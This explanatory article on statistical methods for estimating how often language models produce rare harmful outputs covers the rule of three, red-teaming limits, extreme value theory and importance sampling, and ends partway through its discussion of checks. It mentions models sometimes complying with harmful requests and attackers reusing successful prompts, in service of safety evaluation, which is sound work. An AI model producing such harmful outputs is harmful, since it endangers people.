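# Estimating the probability of rare catastrophic model outputs with tail risk methods

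## Why ordinary testing misses rare harmful outputs

Estimating the probability of rare catastrophic outputs means calculating how likely a language model is to do something it almost never does, such as give a stranger working instructions for a chemical weapon. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text it receives. Developers test each new model for harmful replies before they release it, but the tests cover far fewer queries than the model receives after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with models that process billions of queries a day. OpenAI's ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A year later, OpenAI had more than a billion active users,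 according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each query, it will occur about 1,000 times a day at a billion queries a day. A test of 1,000 queries drawn from the same traffic has a 99.9% chance of missing it, if only because the test is too small.

### Two sources of chance

Both the query a model receives and the answer it gives depend on chance. Nobody knows in advance what users will ask, and models, as companies normally run them, don't have one fixed reply to each query. At every step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and draws one of them, so it can refuse a harmful request one time and comply with the same request another time.

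Most safety testing covers a range of queries but pays little attention to how replies to the same query vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that evaluators typically sample one or a few responses per query, although some queries yield a harmful response only after 10,000 or more samples. Even a coarse verdict can be wrong when it rests on one sample. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, differed from the majority of 20 responses on about 7.5% of prompts.

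The two sources are easy to mix up in a published figure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the model card (the public safety summary) for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Four in 328 is a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated because Anthropic did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

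### Measures of risk

The *target behaviour* is the kind of output whose probability is being estimated. A *grader*, which can be a simple program or another language model, classifies each output as showing that behaviour or not. The grader is part of the behaviour's definition, because a stricter grader counts more outputs and so raises the measured rate even if the model hasn't changed. A *query* is everything the model receives as input, including any standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt) and the earlier turns of the conversation. The *query distribution* is the stated population of queries that a probability refers to, such as all messages to a chat product in March or all the attack prompts that a certain program would generate.

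The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that one sampled response to it shows the target behaviour. Jones and colleagues build their other measures on this one. Given n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the *worst-query risk* is simply the largest of them. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

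aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the probability that one query produces no harmful output. Multiplying the brackets gives the probability that none of the queries produces one, and subtracting that product from 1 gives the probability that at least one does.

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ widely. Suppose that each of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.0001. The worst-query risk is then 0.0001 and the aggregate risk is about 9.5%. If instead 999 of the queries are perfectly safe and one has an elicitation probability of 0.1, the aggregate risk is still only 10%, but the worst-query risk is a thousand times higher. A developer could remove nearly all the danger in this second case by blocking one query, which wouldn't work in the first case because the risk is spread evenly. But an attacker who found that query could send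 it repeatedly.

A third quantity, the average elicitation probability over the query distribution, gives the expected number of failures when multiplied by the number of queries. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a million queries a day with an average probability of one in a million produce one harmful output a day on average. The aggregate risk for such a day is only about 63%, because some days have two or three failures and others have none. For ordinary misbehaviour, the average is usually the figure that matters. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* addresses behaviour so catastrophic that a single occurrence in the whole life of a model would be unacceptable. In that case, the aggregate risk over every query the model will ever answer has to be small, so the tolerable probability per query is far below what a test of ordinary size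 can detect.

### What a clean test excludes

A test that finds no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a tester draws n queries at random from the query distribution and samples one response to each, and the grader flags none. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. At any higher rate, a test of this size would find a failure more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 2.996/n, where 2.996 is −ln(0.05). Statisticians round 2.996 to 3 and call the result the *rule of three*: if n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

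Medical researchers used the rule well before anyone tested a chatbot. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for series of more than 30 patients.

Applied to a model that answers a billion queries a day, it gives the following.

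| Clean tests | Highest rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the same number as the last row for the runs needed to certify that an ordinary computer program fails at most once in a billion runs. For a language model, that is three full days of traffic, and every response would have to be graded and found harmless.

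Small tests can still detect fairly common failures. AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and by Kaur's calculations, a model that fails on 1% of such requests has only a 0.5% chance of completing the test without a failure. That chance rises to 59.4% for a model that fails once in 1,000 requests and 94.9% for one that fails once in 10,000. If a model produces no harmful outputs on AdvBench, the result supports an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate. Kaur recommends publishing that bound instead of reporting only that no harmful output appeared.

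The rule also depends on conditions that real test sets often break, including independence between tests. Benchmarks often contain many prompts built from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt will tend to refuse others from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the standard correction that Kaur applies divides the number of tests by 1.9, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. Repeated sampling has a similar limitation. A thousand harmless responses to one query put an upper bound of 0.3% on that query's elicitation probability but give no bound for other queries.

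The other condition, which is harder to meet, is that the test queries must come from the population that the claim is about. A clean result on one query distribution places no limit on the failure rate under another unless something links the two. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a standard measure of word overlap, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. This shows a gap between the benchmarks and everyday use, but the benchmarks may well resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

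Even when both conditions hold, a clean record on a dangerous task with several steps can support different claims, depending on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that must pass four milestones to complete something dangerous. A tester starts the agent at each milestone ten times, and it fails all 40 times. The tester wants to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts at a milestone. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the claim for only 10 attempts.

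### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

Developers know that random testing is weak against rare failures, so they supplement it with *red-teaming*, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red-teaming as empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities, but notes that red teams sometimes miss them. Red-teaming also cannot show how often failures occur.

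A query adds to the overall failure rate in proportion to both the chance that it arrives and its elicitation probability. A red team that finds a successful attack can measure the elicitation probability by sending the attack many times, but this doesn't show how often anyone else will send it. Red teams also choose queries that seem likely to work, so the share of their attempts that succeed reflects their skill and persistence as well as the model's weakness.

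Red teams do report such shares, which they call *attack success rates*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate has a clear meaning only if the distribution of attack goals, the criteria for success and the test conditions are stated, and that published comparisons often omit these. For example, a team that samples many responses per prompt and counts the most harmful one will report a higher rate than a team that samples once per prompt, even with the same model and prompts.

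An unsuccessful search is also hard to convert into a probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that failing to find risks does not mean they are low, and that results vary with the team's make-up, instructions and tools. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run only one trial by Kaur's accounting, and the rule of three gives no useful bound from a single trial.

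If the red team is good, that one trial can still be strong evidence about whether a model is capable of a harmful output, though it provides very little evidence about how often the model will produce one. Kaur imagines a red team that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take roughly 4,400 randomly drawn prompts to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. The figures are invented for illustration, and Kaur says almost no developer reports how often its red team succeeds against a model already known to be unsafe.

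One can also estimate how often a model produces an output without being able to find an input that causes it. ARC gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, on its input. Finding an input that yields one chosen output is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the function's outputs behave as if they were random. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes methods that would estimate the probability of a catastrophe without first finding an input that causes one.

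### Three sets of methods, and what would make their numbers defensible

Three sets of methods may be able to estimate probabilities below the limit set by the rule of three. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test to the riskier ones that a larger test would contain. Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then reweights the results to estimate the true probability. Related methods include multilevel splitting, which breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. Banks developed the third set to model operational risk (losses from fraud, error and system failure). These models estimate how often losses occur and how large each one is, then combine the two into a distribution of total yearly loss.

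Tail risk methods all rely on assumptions to estimate probabilities too small for ordinary testing to measure, and they all produce a number whether or not those assumptions hold. For an estimate to be defensible, its author must name the query distribution it refers to and give an error range. Another person must be able to check the assumptions, and someone must have compared estimates made the same way with what actually happened.

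Comparing predictions with outcomes is the most demanding part of validation, but it is already feasible for common misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) fixed their predicted rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in an OpenAI model before they looked at measurements from real use. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). For rarer behaviour, researchers usually take a very large number of plain samples to get a *brute-force estimate* of the frequency, then compare it with the estimate from a method that uses less compute. This works only for probabilities large enough to measure by brute force. Support for an estimate of one in a billion has to come from how well the same method did at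 one in 10,000 or one in a million, and from some reason to think that the tail keeps its shape from there down to one in a billion.

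## What extreme value theory proves and what it assumes

Extreme value theory offers a mathematical reason to expect a tail to keep its shape beyond the data. Civil engineers were among its first users because they had to build for forces greater than any on record. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, gives the example of a designer who has to extrapolate from 10 years of sea-level records to build a sea wall that must last 100 years.

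The theory requires a quantity that varies in size between observations. If a grader only marks outputs as harmful or harmless, 1,000 harmless outputs provide nothing to extrapolate from. The elicitation probability varies from query to query, so it can take the place of the sea level. Most queries have tiny values and a few have larger ones, while the most dangerous queries may have higher values than any in the sample.

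### The theorem on maxima

Let X₁ to Xₙ be independent draws from one distribution, let F(z) be the probability that a single draw is at most z, and let Mₙ be the largest of the n draws. The largest is at most z only if all of them are, so

P(Mₙ ≤ z) = F(z)ⁿ

This is exact but not much use, because nobody knows F precisely in the tail, and raising it to the power n magnifies small errors. If F(z) is 0.999, the probability that the largest of 1,000 draws is at or below z is 37%, but if F(z) is 0.998, it is 14%.

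Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett found a way round this in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko completed their argument in 1943. Instead of estimating F, they worked out what the distribution of the maximum can look like when n is large. The maximum drifts upwards as n grows, so they subtracted a constant bₙ from it and divided by another constant aₙ to hold it in place. The *Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem* concerns the case where (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ settles down to some limiting distribution that isn't a single point. That limit must then have the form

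G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

wherever the square bracket is positive. Here μ sets the location, σ (always positive) sets the spread, and ξ is the shape parameter. When ξ is positive, the tail decays like a power law. When it is negative, the tail has an end point. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(z − μ)/σ)), the *Gumbel distribution*, whose tail decays exponentially. Draws from an exponential distribution lead to ξ = 0, and draws spread evenly between 0 and 1 lead to ξ = −1.

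Surprisingly few limits are possible, whatever F is. Coles compares the result to the central limit theorem, by which averages of many draws tend towards a normal distribution. His outline of the proof starts from the fact that the largest of 1,000 draws is also the largest of ten maxima, each from 100 draws. If maxima have a limiting distribution, the maximum of several draws from it must have the same distribution, apart from a shift and a change of scale, and only distributions of the form G have this property.

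### The theorem on excesses

An analyst can keep every observation above a high threshold u and study the *excess*, the amount by which it passes u. This retains large values that would be discarded by keeping only the largest value from each year or batch. *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times* (de Haan, 1971) introduced the idea with a light bulb that has already burned for t hours. If lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the remaining life has the same distribution however old the bulb is. If they follow a power law, the remaining life grows in proportion to the bulb's age.

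The general result rests on De Haan and Balkema (1974), in *Residual life time at great age*, and on Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*. Under the *Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem*, if the maxima of a distribution have a limit of the form G, then for a high enough threshold

P(X − u > y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The right-hand side describes the *generalized Pareto distribution*. Its ξ is the same as in the theorem on maxima, but its scale σ is different and generally changes with u. If σ is chosen to suit each u, the largest gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as u rises towards the upper end of the distribution. Pickands observed that the required condition holds for all common continuous distributions, so the practical difficulty is usually knowing how high the threshold has to be.

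### From the theorem to an estimate

To exceed a level x above the threshold, an observation must first pass u and then go on to pass x. The share of the sample above u estimates the probability of passing u, and the theorem supplies the rest:

P(X > x) ≈ (Nᵤ/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

X is a new observation, x is the level of concern, u is the threshold, n is the sample size, and Nᵤ is the number of observations above u. The scale σ, in the same units as X, sets the typical size of an excess, and ξ is the shape parameter. When ξ = 0, the second factor becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ). When ξ is negative, the estimate is zero for every x at or above u − σ/ξ.

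Coles works through the procedure with 17,531 daily rainfall totals from 48 years of records, starting with the choice of threshold. A threshold that is too low biases the result by including ordinary values that the theorem doesn't cover, and one that is too high leaves too few points. To help choose, he plots the average excess against the threshold, which should give a roughly straight line wherever the generalized Pareto distribution fits. The rainfall plot was curved below about 30 millimetres, fairly straight from there to about 60, and fell sharply after that. Only six days exceeded 60 millimetres, too few for a reliable fit, so Coles chose 30, which left 152 days. He then confirmed that the estimate of ξ stayed about the same at other thresholds, allowing for sampling error. The choice still involves judgement, and Embrechts, Resnick and Samorodnitsky (1999), in *Extreme Value Theory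 as a Risk Management Tool*, call the best threshold difficult, if not impossible, to obtain.

We then fit σ and ξ, usually by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed excesses most probable. For the rainfall data, Coles obtained σ = 7.44 and ξ = 0.184. He compared the fitted distribution with the observed excesses and found no cause for concern. This check could have ruled the model out, but it tests the fit only at levels that rain had already reached.

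Finally, Coles extrapolated to the daily rainfall that should be exceeded once in 100 years, and got 106 millimetres. The usual symmetric 95% interval ran from 66 to 147. Rain had exceeded 66 millimetres six times in 48 years, so the lower end was clearly too low. An interval calculated directly from the likelihood, which needn't be symmetric, ran from 82 to 186. Most of the uncertainty was therefore above the estimate, which a symmetric interval can't show.

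### How much depends on the shape parameter

Suppose that 1% of observations lie above the threshold and that σ = 1. What is the chance that a new observation exceeds the threshold by more than 10?

If ξ = −0.1, the tail ends exactly at that level, so the bracket is 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0 and the probability is 0. If ξ = 0, the probability is 0.01 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 4.5 in 10 million. If ξ = 0.2, it is 0.01 × 3⁻⁵, or about 4 in 100,000. For a model that answers a billion queries a day, these probabilities would mean zero, about 450 and about 41,000 queries beyond the level each day.

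A small test can't distinguish these cases because the three tails look much the same where the data are. The table shows how many of 40 observations above the threshold should exceed it by a given amount.

| Amount above the threshold | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 13.9 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| More than 2 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| More than 4 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| More than 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

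A count of five or six typically varies by about two through chance, so the differences in the second row are small enough to be chance. One or two very large values would favour ξ = 0.2, but there is a fair chance of seeing none even if ξ is 0.2.

In large samples, the standard error of the estimated ξ is approximately (1 + ξ)/√Nᵤ. With 40 excesses and a true value of 0, that is about 0.16, so estimates of −0.1 and 0.2 would both be unsurprising. Reducing two standard errors to 0.1 takes about 400 excesses, or 40,000 observations if 1% of them pass the threshold.

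The same happens with real data. Coles fitted 37 large daily rises in the Dow Jones share index, out of 1,303 daily changes, and estimated ξ at 0.288 with a standard error of 0.258. The 95% interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.79. In the example above, with σ still fixed at 1, the lower end of that interval gives a probability of zero and the upper end gives about 6 in 10,000. The standard error for the 152 days of heavy rain was smaller, at 0.101, but that still leaves a wide range after a long extrapolation.

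### One stable distribution

Both theorems, in their basic form, assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. Coles warns that a "1,000-year" sea level has meaning only if conditions stay the same, and prefers to describe it as a level that is unlikely to be reached in any one year under current conditions. For a language model, conditions change whenever the developer updates the model or its system prompt, or when users learn a new way around its safeguards. A tail fitted to ordinary traffic doesn't cover attackers, and neither does a test on that traffic that finds no failures.

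Statisticians can allow for some kinds of change. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak, 2025) models European losses from floods, storms and extreme temperatures between 1980 and 2023, letting the frequency of extreme losses vary over time but holding the shape parameter ξ fixed. That assumption is reasonable for weather, but anyone applying it to a language model would have to show that an update changes how often extreme queries occur without changing the shape of the tail.

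Pacifici and colleagues also caution that the usual theorem suits continuous quantities and can fail for counts, so they use a discrete version of the generalized Pareto distribution for numbers of deaths. The caution also applies to safety tests, because a tester who estimates each elicitation probability from 100 responses can get only 101 different values. For a rare behaviour, nearly all the estimates will be zero.

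### Dependence between extremes

Floods and market crashes cluster, so the assumption of independence often fails. Coles shows that the limit in the theorem on maxima still keeps the same form, with the same ξ, as long as the series is stable over time and extreme values far apart in it are nearly independent. Dependence between neighbouring values reduces the effective sample size. The *extremal index* θ measures this dependence. It is a number between 0 and 1, roughly equal to one divided by the average size of a cluster of extremes, and the largest of n dependent values behaves like the largest of about nθ independent ones.

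If dangerous queries always arrived in groups of ten near-copies, θ would be about 0.1. The worst of a million queries would then look like the worst of 100,000 independent ones. Coles points out that the limiting formula also becomes a poorer approximation because the effective sample is smaller.

Excesses over a threshold need more care when they cluster. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) note that treating clustered excesses as independent should still give estimates that converge on the right values, but the standard errors may be too small. The common remedy is *declustering*, in which the analyst groups neighbouring excesses, keeps only the highest in each group and fits the distribution to those. The result can depend on how far apart two excesses must be to count as separate.

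Unlike hydrologists, safety testers can draw queries at random from a large log, which makes the sample independent by design. But the traffic they are forecasting may still be clustered. A successful attack prompt that spreads online could also recur for months, which would break the condition that extremes far apart in time are nearly independent.

### Finite samples and the upper limit of 1

The theorems describe what happens as the sample or the threshold grows without limit. They don't guarantee any particular accuracy for 1,000 queries, or for a threshold that 1% of queries exceed.

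The normal distribution shows how large the error can be even with unlimited data. Its limiting shape parameter ξ is exactly 0, so an exponential tail is correct in the limit. Suppose an analyst sets the threshold at the top 1%, knows the average excess over it exactly, and uses an exponential tail to estimate the chance of a value more than five standard deviations above the mean. The estimate is about 3.7 in a million, which is about 13 times the true figure of 0.29 in a million. Letting ξ vary doesn't fix this. The generalized Pareto distribution that matches both the average and the variance of the excesses has ξ ≈ −0.09. Its estimate is less than a quarter of the true figure, and it rules out values more than about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, although the normal distribution has no upper limit.

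An elicitation probability can't exceed 1, and a distribution with a finite upper end can't have a positive ξ in the limit. But the highest values in a small test may be around 0.001, far enough below 1 that the tail can look like a power law. An analyst who fits a positive ξ to those values and extrapolates far enough will assign some probability to impossible elicitation probabilities, such as 2 or 5.

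Coles finds the same problem in physical data. A model he fitted to the breaking strengths of glass fibres allowed negative strengths, and models fitted to rainfall often imply that a day's rain has no upper limit. He takes such results as a warning against extrapolating very far beyond the data, and recommends weighing the formula's results against physical knowledge.

An analyst can avoid impossible values by changing the scale. If p is the elicitation probability, −ln(−ln p) grows without limit as p approaches 1, so every value on the new scale corresponds to a valid probability. The analyst must then make an assumption about the tail on that scale. Jones and colleagues, for example, assume a Gumbel tail in their forecasts for language models. Rescaling can't show that the observed values are already far enough into the tail.

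### The case for extrapolating anyway

Some decisions require a number that the data can't supply directly. Embrechts, Klüppelberg and Mikosch's *Modelling Extremal Events for Insurance and Finance* gives the example of a Dutch sea dyke. Somebody has to choose its height, and a scientist who refuses to answer the question leaves the choice to guesswork. The book quotes the statistician Jonathan Tawn, who says that extreme value theory "cannot do magic" but does much better than guesswork or fitting an arbitrary curve. Coles similarly concedes that extrapolation takes a leap of faith, but argues that a method with some rationale is better than one with none.

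Using the wrong kind of curve can produce enormous errors. Embrechts, Resnick and Samorodnitsky simulated 99,000 values from a model of financial returns, fitted a power-law tail to the 400 largest of the first 10,000, and predicted how often the other 89,000 would exceed various high levels. They predicted 159 values per million above 10 and found 180, based on 16 observations. Above 20, they predicted 11 per million and found 11, based on a single observation. A normal distribution fitted to the first 10,000 values put the chance of exceeding 10 at about 5 in 10 trillion, which was too low by a factor of several hundred million. The test favoured the power-law method, since the simulated process has a power-law tail by construction.

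In their book, Embrechts and colleagues were reluctant to plot estimates far beyond their insurance data, because the confidence intervals depend on mathematical assumptions that nobody can verify in practice. The sea-wall designer extrapolates from 10 years to 100, a factor of ten, while a tester who goes from 1,000 queries to a billion extrapolates by a factor of a million. The further the extrapolation, the more the estimate depends on ξ. In the worked example, the level that one observation in 10,000 exceeds is 3.7, 4.6 or 7.6 above the threshold, depending on which of the three values of ξ is correct. For one in a billion, it is 8, 16 or 121.

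An analyst can check such a forecast against a cruder bound that doesn't involve ξ. Del Castillo and Puig (2025), in *Evaluating Probabilities Without Model Risk*, say that extreme value theory has no serious competitor for extrapolation, but they note that it can converge slowly and that the threshold is hard to choose. As a complement, they propose an upper bound on the chance of exceeding a level ν beyond the sample's largest value:

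P(X > ν) ≤ 3 × (largest value)/(n × ν)

The 3 corresponds to 95% confidence. At the largest value, the bound reduces to 3/n, the rule of three. Above it, the bound falls in proportion to 1/ν, and it holds as long as the true tail falls at least that fast. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 randomly drawn queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01. The chance that a new query has an elicitation probability above 0.5 is then at most 6 in 100,000. At a billion queries a day, that would still allow 60,000 such queries daily.

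## How importance sampling and splitting measure small probabilities

Unlike extrapolation, importance sampling and multilevel splitting make the rare event happen many times over, then correct for having done so.

Importance sampling and splitting aim to measure small probabilities with fewer draws than plain sampling needs. If an event has probability p, the share of n independent draws that show it has a relative variance (its variance divided by p²) of (1 − p)/(np), as Cérou and Guyader (2014) note in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*. The relative error is the square root of this. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, a relative error of 10% takes about 1 million draws, of which about 100 will show the event. Each tenfold fall in p requires ten times as many draws. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, give a figure of 10 million model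 runs for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. A rate of one in a billion would take 100 billion runs.

### The estimator

Let f(x) be the probability of an outcome x under the distribution of interest. The outcome could be a response to one fixed query, or a query from the query distribution. Let h(x) be 1 if the grader finds the target behaviour and 0 if not, so that p is the sum of f(x)h(x) over all outcomes. The tester draws from a proposal distribution g instead, for example the same model altered so that it refuses less often. Each draw gets an *importance weight* of f(x)/g(x), and the estimate is

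p̂ = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

If g makes a harmful response 1,000 times as likely as f does, that response will turn up 1,000 times too often, so each appearance counts for a thousandth. The expected value of each term is

Σ g(x) × h(x) × f(x)/g(x) = Σ f(x)h(x) = p

The g cancels, so the estimator is unbiased. Its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals p, even if the tester chose a poor proposal.

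The weights are easy to calculate for a language model's responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of the model's probabilities for its successive words, and the tester needs this probability from both the original model and the altered one. The weights are harder to calculate for queries. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that importance sampling over inputs requires the exact probability of each input, which nobody knows for messages from real users.

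The cancellation works only where g(x) is above zero, so the proposal must give some probability to every harmful outcome that f can produce. This requirement is called the *support condition*. If the proposal never produces some kind of harmful response, the estimate omits that kind however many draws the tester takes. A model that can write any sequence of words technically meets the condition, but a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss a response to which the proposal gives a probability of one in a trillion trillion.

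The variance, which Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) set out in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, is

Var(p̂) = (1/n) × (Σ h(x) × f(x)²/g(x) − p²)

The sum becomes very large if g(x) is much smaller than f(x) for some harmful outcomes. Owen (2018) says in his *Monte Carlo* lectures that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but can also give infinite variance.

The best possible proposal is f(x)h(x)/p, the original distribution restricted to harmful outcomes. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. But the formula contains p, which the tester is trying to estimate. Drawing from this distribution also requires generating only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the original model. The obvious way to do that is to sample from the original model and discard the harmless responses, which takes as much computation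 as plain sampling.

An imperfect proposal can still greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and the proposal makes every harmful response 1,000 times as likely. One draw in ten is then harmful, and a relative error of 10% takes 900 draws instead of a million. This reduction depends on the proposal raising the probability of every kind of harmful response by roughly the same factor.

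### How many draws a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis measure how far g is from the ideal proposal f* by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* L, which is the average of ln(f*(x)/g(x)) over outcomes x drawn from f*. They prove that roughly e^L draws are both necessary and sufficient for a small relative error, provided that the logarithm stays close to its average. With far fewer draws, the estimate will probably be too low. For plain sampling, the ratio f*/g is always 1/p, so e^L is 1/p. In the example with 900 draws, e^L is only 10. The estimate starts to become usable at about e^L draws, but a 10% error takes more.

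Because L is in the exponent, a modest mismatch can greatly increase the number of samples needed. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for normal distributions. Suppose a system fails when one particular combination of many normally distributed inputs exceeds five standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. The proposal shifts the inputs towards failure without changing their spread. By these formulas, e^L is about 5 if the shift points in exactly the right direction, about 145 if it is off by 30 degrees, and about 120,000 if it is off by 60 degrees. At 90 degrees no shift helps, and e^L is about 3.5 million, the same as for plain sampling.

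The divergence is often a better measure of difficulty than the variance. A few huge weights can dominate the variance, but they affect the divergence less because it averages the logarithms of the weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) includes a case where the error measured by variance is infinite but the divergence is finite, so a large enough sample still works.

Beh and colleagues also found an exact condition that doesn't require the logarithm to stay near its average. The number of draws must be large compared with f*(x)/g(x) for nearly all the outcomes that f* produces. The expected number of harmful draws must therefore be large too, but they prove that this isn't always enough. A proposal can produce many harmful responses and still give a poor estimate if it rarely produces the ones that are likely under f*.

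### Choosing a proposal by cross-entropy

Nobody can calculate L in advance, because it depends on the unknown f*. The *cross-entropy method* instead searches a family of proposals for the member closest to f*. Minimising the divergence from f* is equivalent to maximising the average of ln g(x) over harmful outcomes, which the tester can estimate with importance weights.

The tester draws a sample from a rough proposal, keeps the harmful outcomes and weights each one by f(x) divided by its probability under that proposal. The tester then picks the member of the family that maximises the weighted sum of ln g(x), where g(x) is the probability that member gives to x, draws a new sample from it and repeats. For example, Angell and colleagues use a family of altered models that differ in how strongly the tester has pushed them towards harm. Kim and colleagues use a table of probabilities for the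 names and numbers in a maths problem.

If the first sample contains no harmful outcomes, Kim and colleagues' algorithm has nothing to fit the proposal to, so it leaves the proposal unchanged and draws again. The usual alternative is to fit the proposal to the draws that came closest to a harmful outcome, then make the cutoff stricter each round until only harmful outcomes meet it.

In either case, the method learns only from failures it has already found, or from draws close to them. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tests such a method on a problem with three failure regions, one of which is easy to miss. A light-tailed proposal missed that region as it adapted and gave a biased estimate. A heavier-tailed proposal, which spreads more of its draws far from the known failures, did better.

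### A missed route

Suppose a model produces a harmful response to some query 10 times in 100,000. Two of the ten are blunt answers to the request (route A), and eight are stories in which a character explains the method (route B). The tester builds a proposal distribution that takes route A in half of its draws but route B only once in a million.

The tester draws 1,000 responses. There is a 99.9% chance that none takes route B. About 500 take route A, each with a weight of 0.00002/0.5, or 0.00004. The estimate is therefore about 2 in 100,000, with an apparent relative error of 3%. The true probability is five times as high, more than 100 apparent standard errors above the estimate.

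The estimator is still unbiased. In about one run in 1,000, a response takes route B, with a weight of 0.00008/0.000001, or 80. That single draw raises the estimate to about 8,000 in 100,000, which is 800 times the true probability. Averaged over all possible runs, these rare overestimates exactly balance the usual underestimates. A tester who does only one run will almost certainly get an underestimate, even though the estimator is unbiased.

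Reaching a relative error of 10% with this proposal would take about 64 million draws, compared with 1 million for plain sampling. The e^L rule gives only about 44,000, which is far too low because the logarithm of f*/g doesn't stay near its average here. It has two very different values, one for each route. Under Beh and colleagues' condition, the sample must be large compared with 800,000, the ratio for route B.

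Mathematicians have proved in simple cases that an estimate can leave out some of the failures while its error appears small. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) consider a normal variable that counts as a failure if it is very high or very low, and a proposal centred on the high failures. With any feasible sample size, the estimate settles near the probability of the high failures alone, and the apparent error is small. In *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, Balsubramani (2026) aimed a proposal at one of four equally likely routes and got a quarter of the true probability, again with a small reported error. In an example from *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), the estimate is about 46%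 too low even though the region that 1,000 draws almost surely miss is the less likely of two.

### Checks and safeguards

The most common check is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted draws that would carry about as much information as the weighted ones. The usual formula is (Σw)²/Σw², applied here to the weights of the harmful draws. If 99 harmful draws have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 99, the effective sample size is only about 4 because one draw dominates the estimate. In the missed-route example, 500 harmful draws have identical weights, so the effective sample size is 500. The check doesn't detect the missed route because it uses only the draws the tester has.

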